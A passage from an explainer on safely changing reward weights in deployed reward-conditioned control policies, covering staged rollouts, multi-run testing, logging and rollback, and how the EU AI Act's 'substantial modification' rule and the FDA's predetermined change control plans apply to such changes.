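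The operator should run the same tests on every setting in the region, among several kinds of traffic or people, and require each setting to pass more than once. *CounterPlay* repeated each promising retry with fresh random draws, and 12% failed the second time. Without this check, the final score barely changed, but at-fault collisions rose from 2.57% to 3.1%. The tests should also measure quantities that the reward omits and include a list of cases that already work, so that the operator notices if one of those cases breaks.

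In a staged release, the operator applies the new setting to a few machines first and compares them with the rest over the same period, so that busy weeks don't distort the comparison. Suppose a warehouse switches five of its 100 robots. The operator would notice within a shift if near misses rose from one an hour to six, but not if serious accidents rose from one to two per 10,000 hours. Five robots working 40 hours a week take almost a year to cover 10,000 hours, and even then the operator would expect only two accidents instead of one.

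A small trial also reveals little about what happens when changed machines meet each other. In the Tartu driving experiments, collisions were especially common when both drivers had a very low collision weight. If an operator lowers that weight on 5% of cars, only one random pair in 400 consists of two changed cars, but after a full release every pair does. The operator can simulate the full fleet with the new weight, then expand from 5% to 100% in several steps.

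Policies of this kind usually train with the same weights for a whole episode, so the safest time to change the weights is between tasks. Switching during a task can also work. *CounterPlay* changed the driving style partway through failed tasks, with the network's memory intact, and in 41% of its searches at least one of the five styles reached the goal without causing additional harm to other vehicles. That figure counts the best of five attempts, so it doesn't show how often a single switch goes wrong.

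Logs should record the condition, the version of the network, who changed the setting and why, and what happened afterwards. With enough detail, an investigator can recreate an incident in the simulator under both the old and the new condition. To roll back a change, the operator needs the previous network and condition ready to load, and a limit, set before the release, that triggers the rollback. The limit should use a different measure from the one the change was meant to improve. In the warehouse, it could use near misses but not deliveries, because deliveries rise as the robot gets more dangerous.

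### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties for some changes of this sort. High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must meet strict requirements and pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) defines this as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A customer who makes such a change takes on the legal role of provider.

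In a hypothetical example from CERRE that resembles changing reward weights, an HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights for candidates and lower the shortlist cut-off. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE does not say whether this counts as a substantial modification, and asks for official guidance. A vendor could reduce this uncertainty by describing and testing a range of weights in the first assessment, since the definition covers only unplanned changes. The Act makes a similar exception for systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

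These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties start in August 2028. The Commission must also publish guidelines on substantial modification, which its AI Office was still preparing in June 2026.

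### Predetermined change control plans in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for planned changes to medical devices. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a plan along with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without a new application for each.

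In an invented example, such a plan for an insulin pump with a reward-conditioned policy might name a range for the weight on avoiding low blood sugar, the simulated and clinical tests that each new value must pass, and the expected effect on patients. The FDA would judge a real plan on its details. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, say that some modifications still need a new submission. The FDA issued the final guidance in August 2025, but the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable duties.

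Changing one device under an approved plan can cause harm through another device that the plan doesn't cover. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the scores no longer mean what they did when the second system was tested, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.
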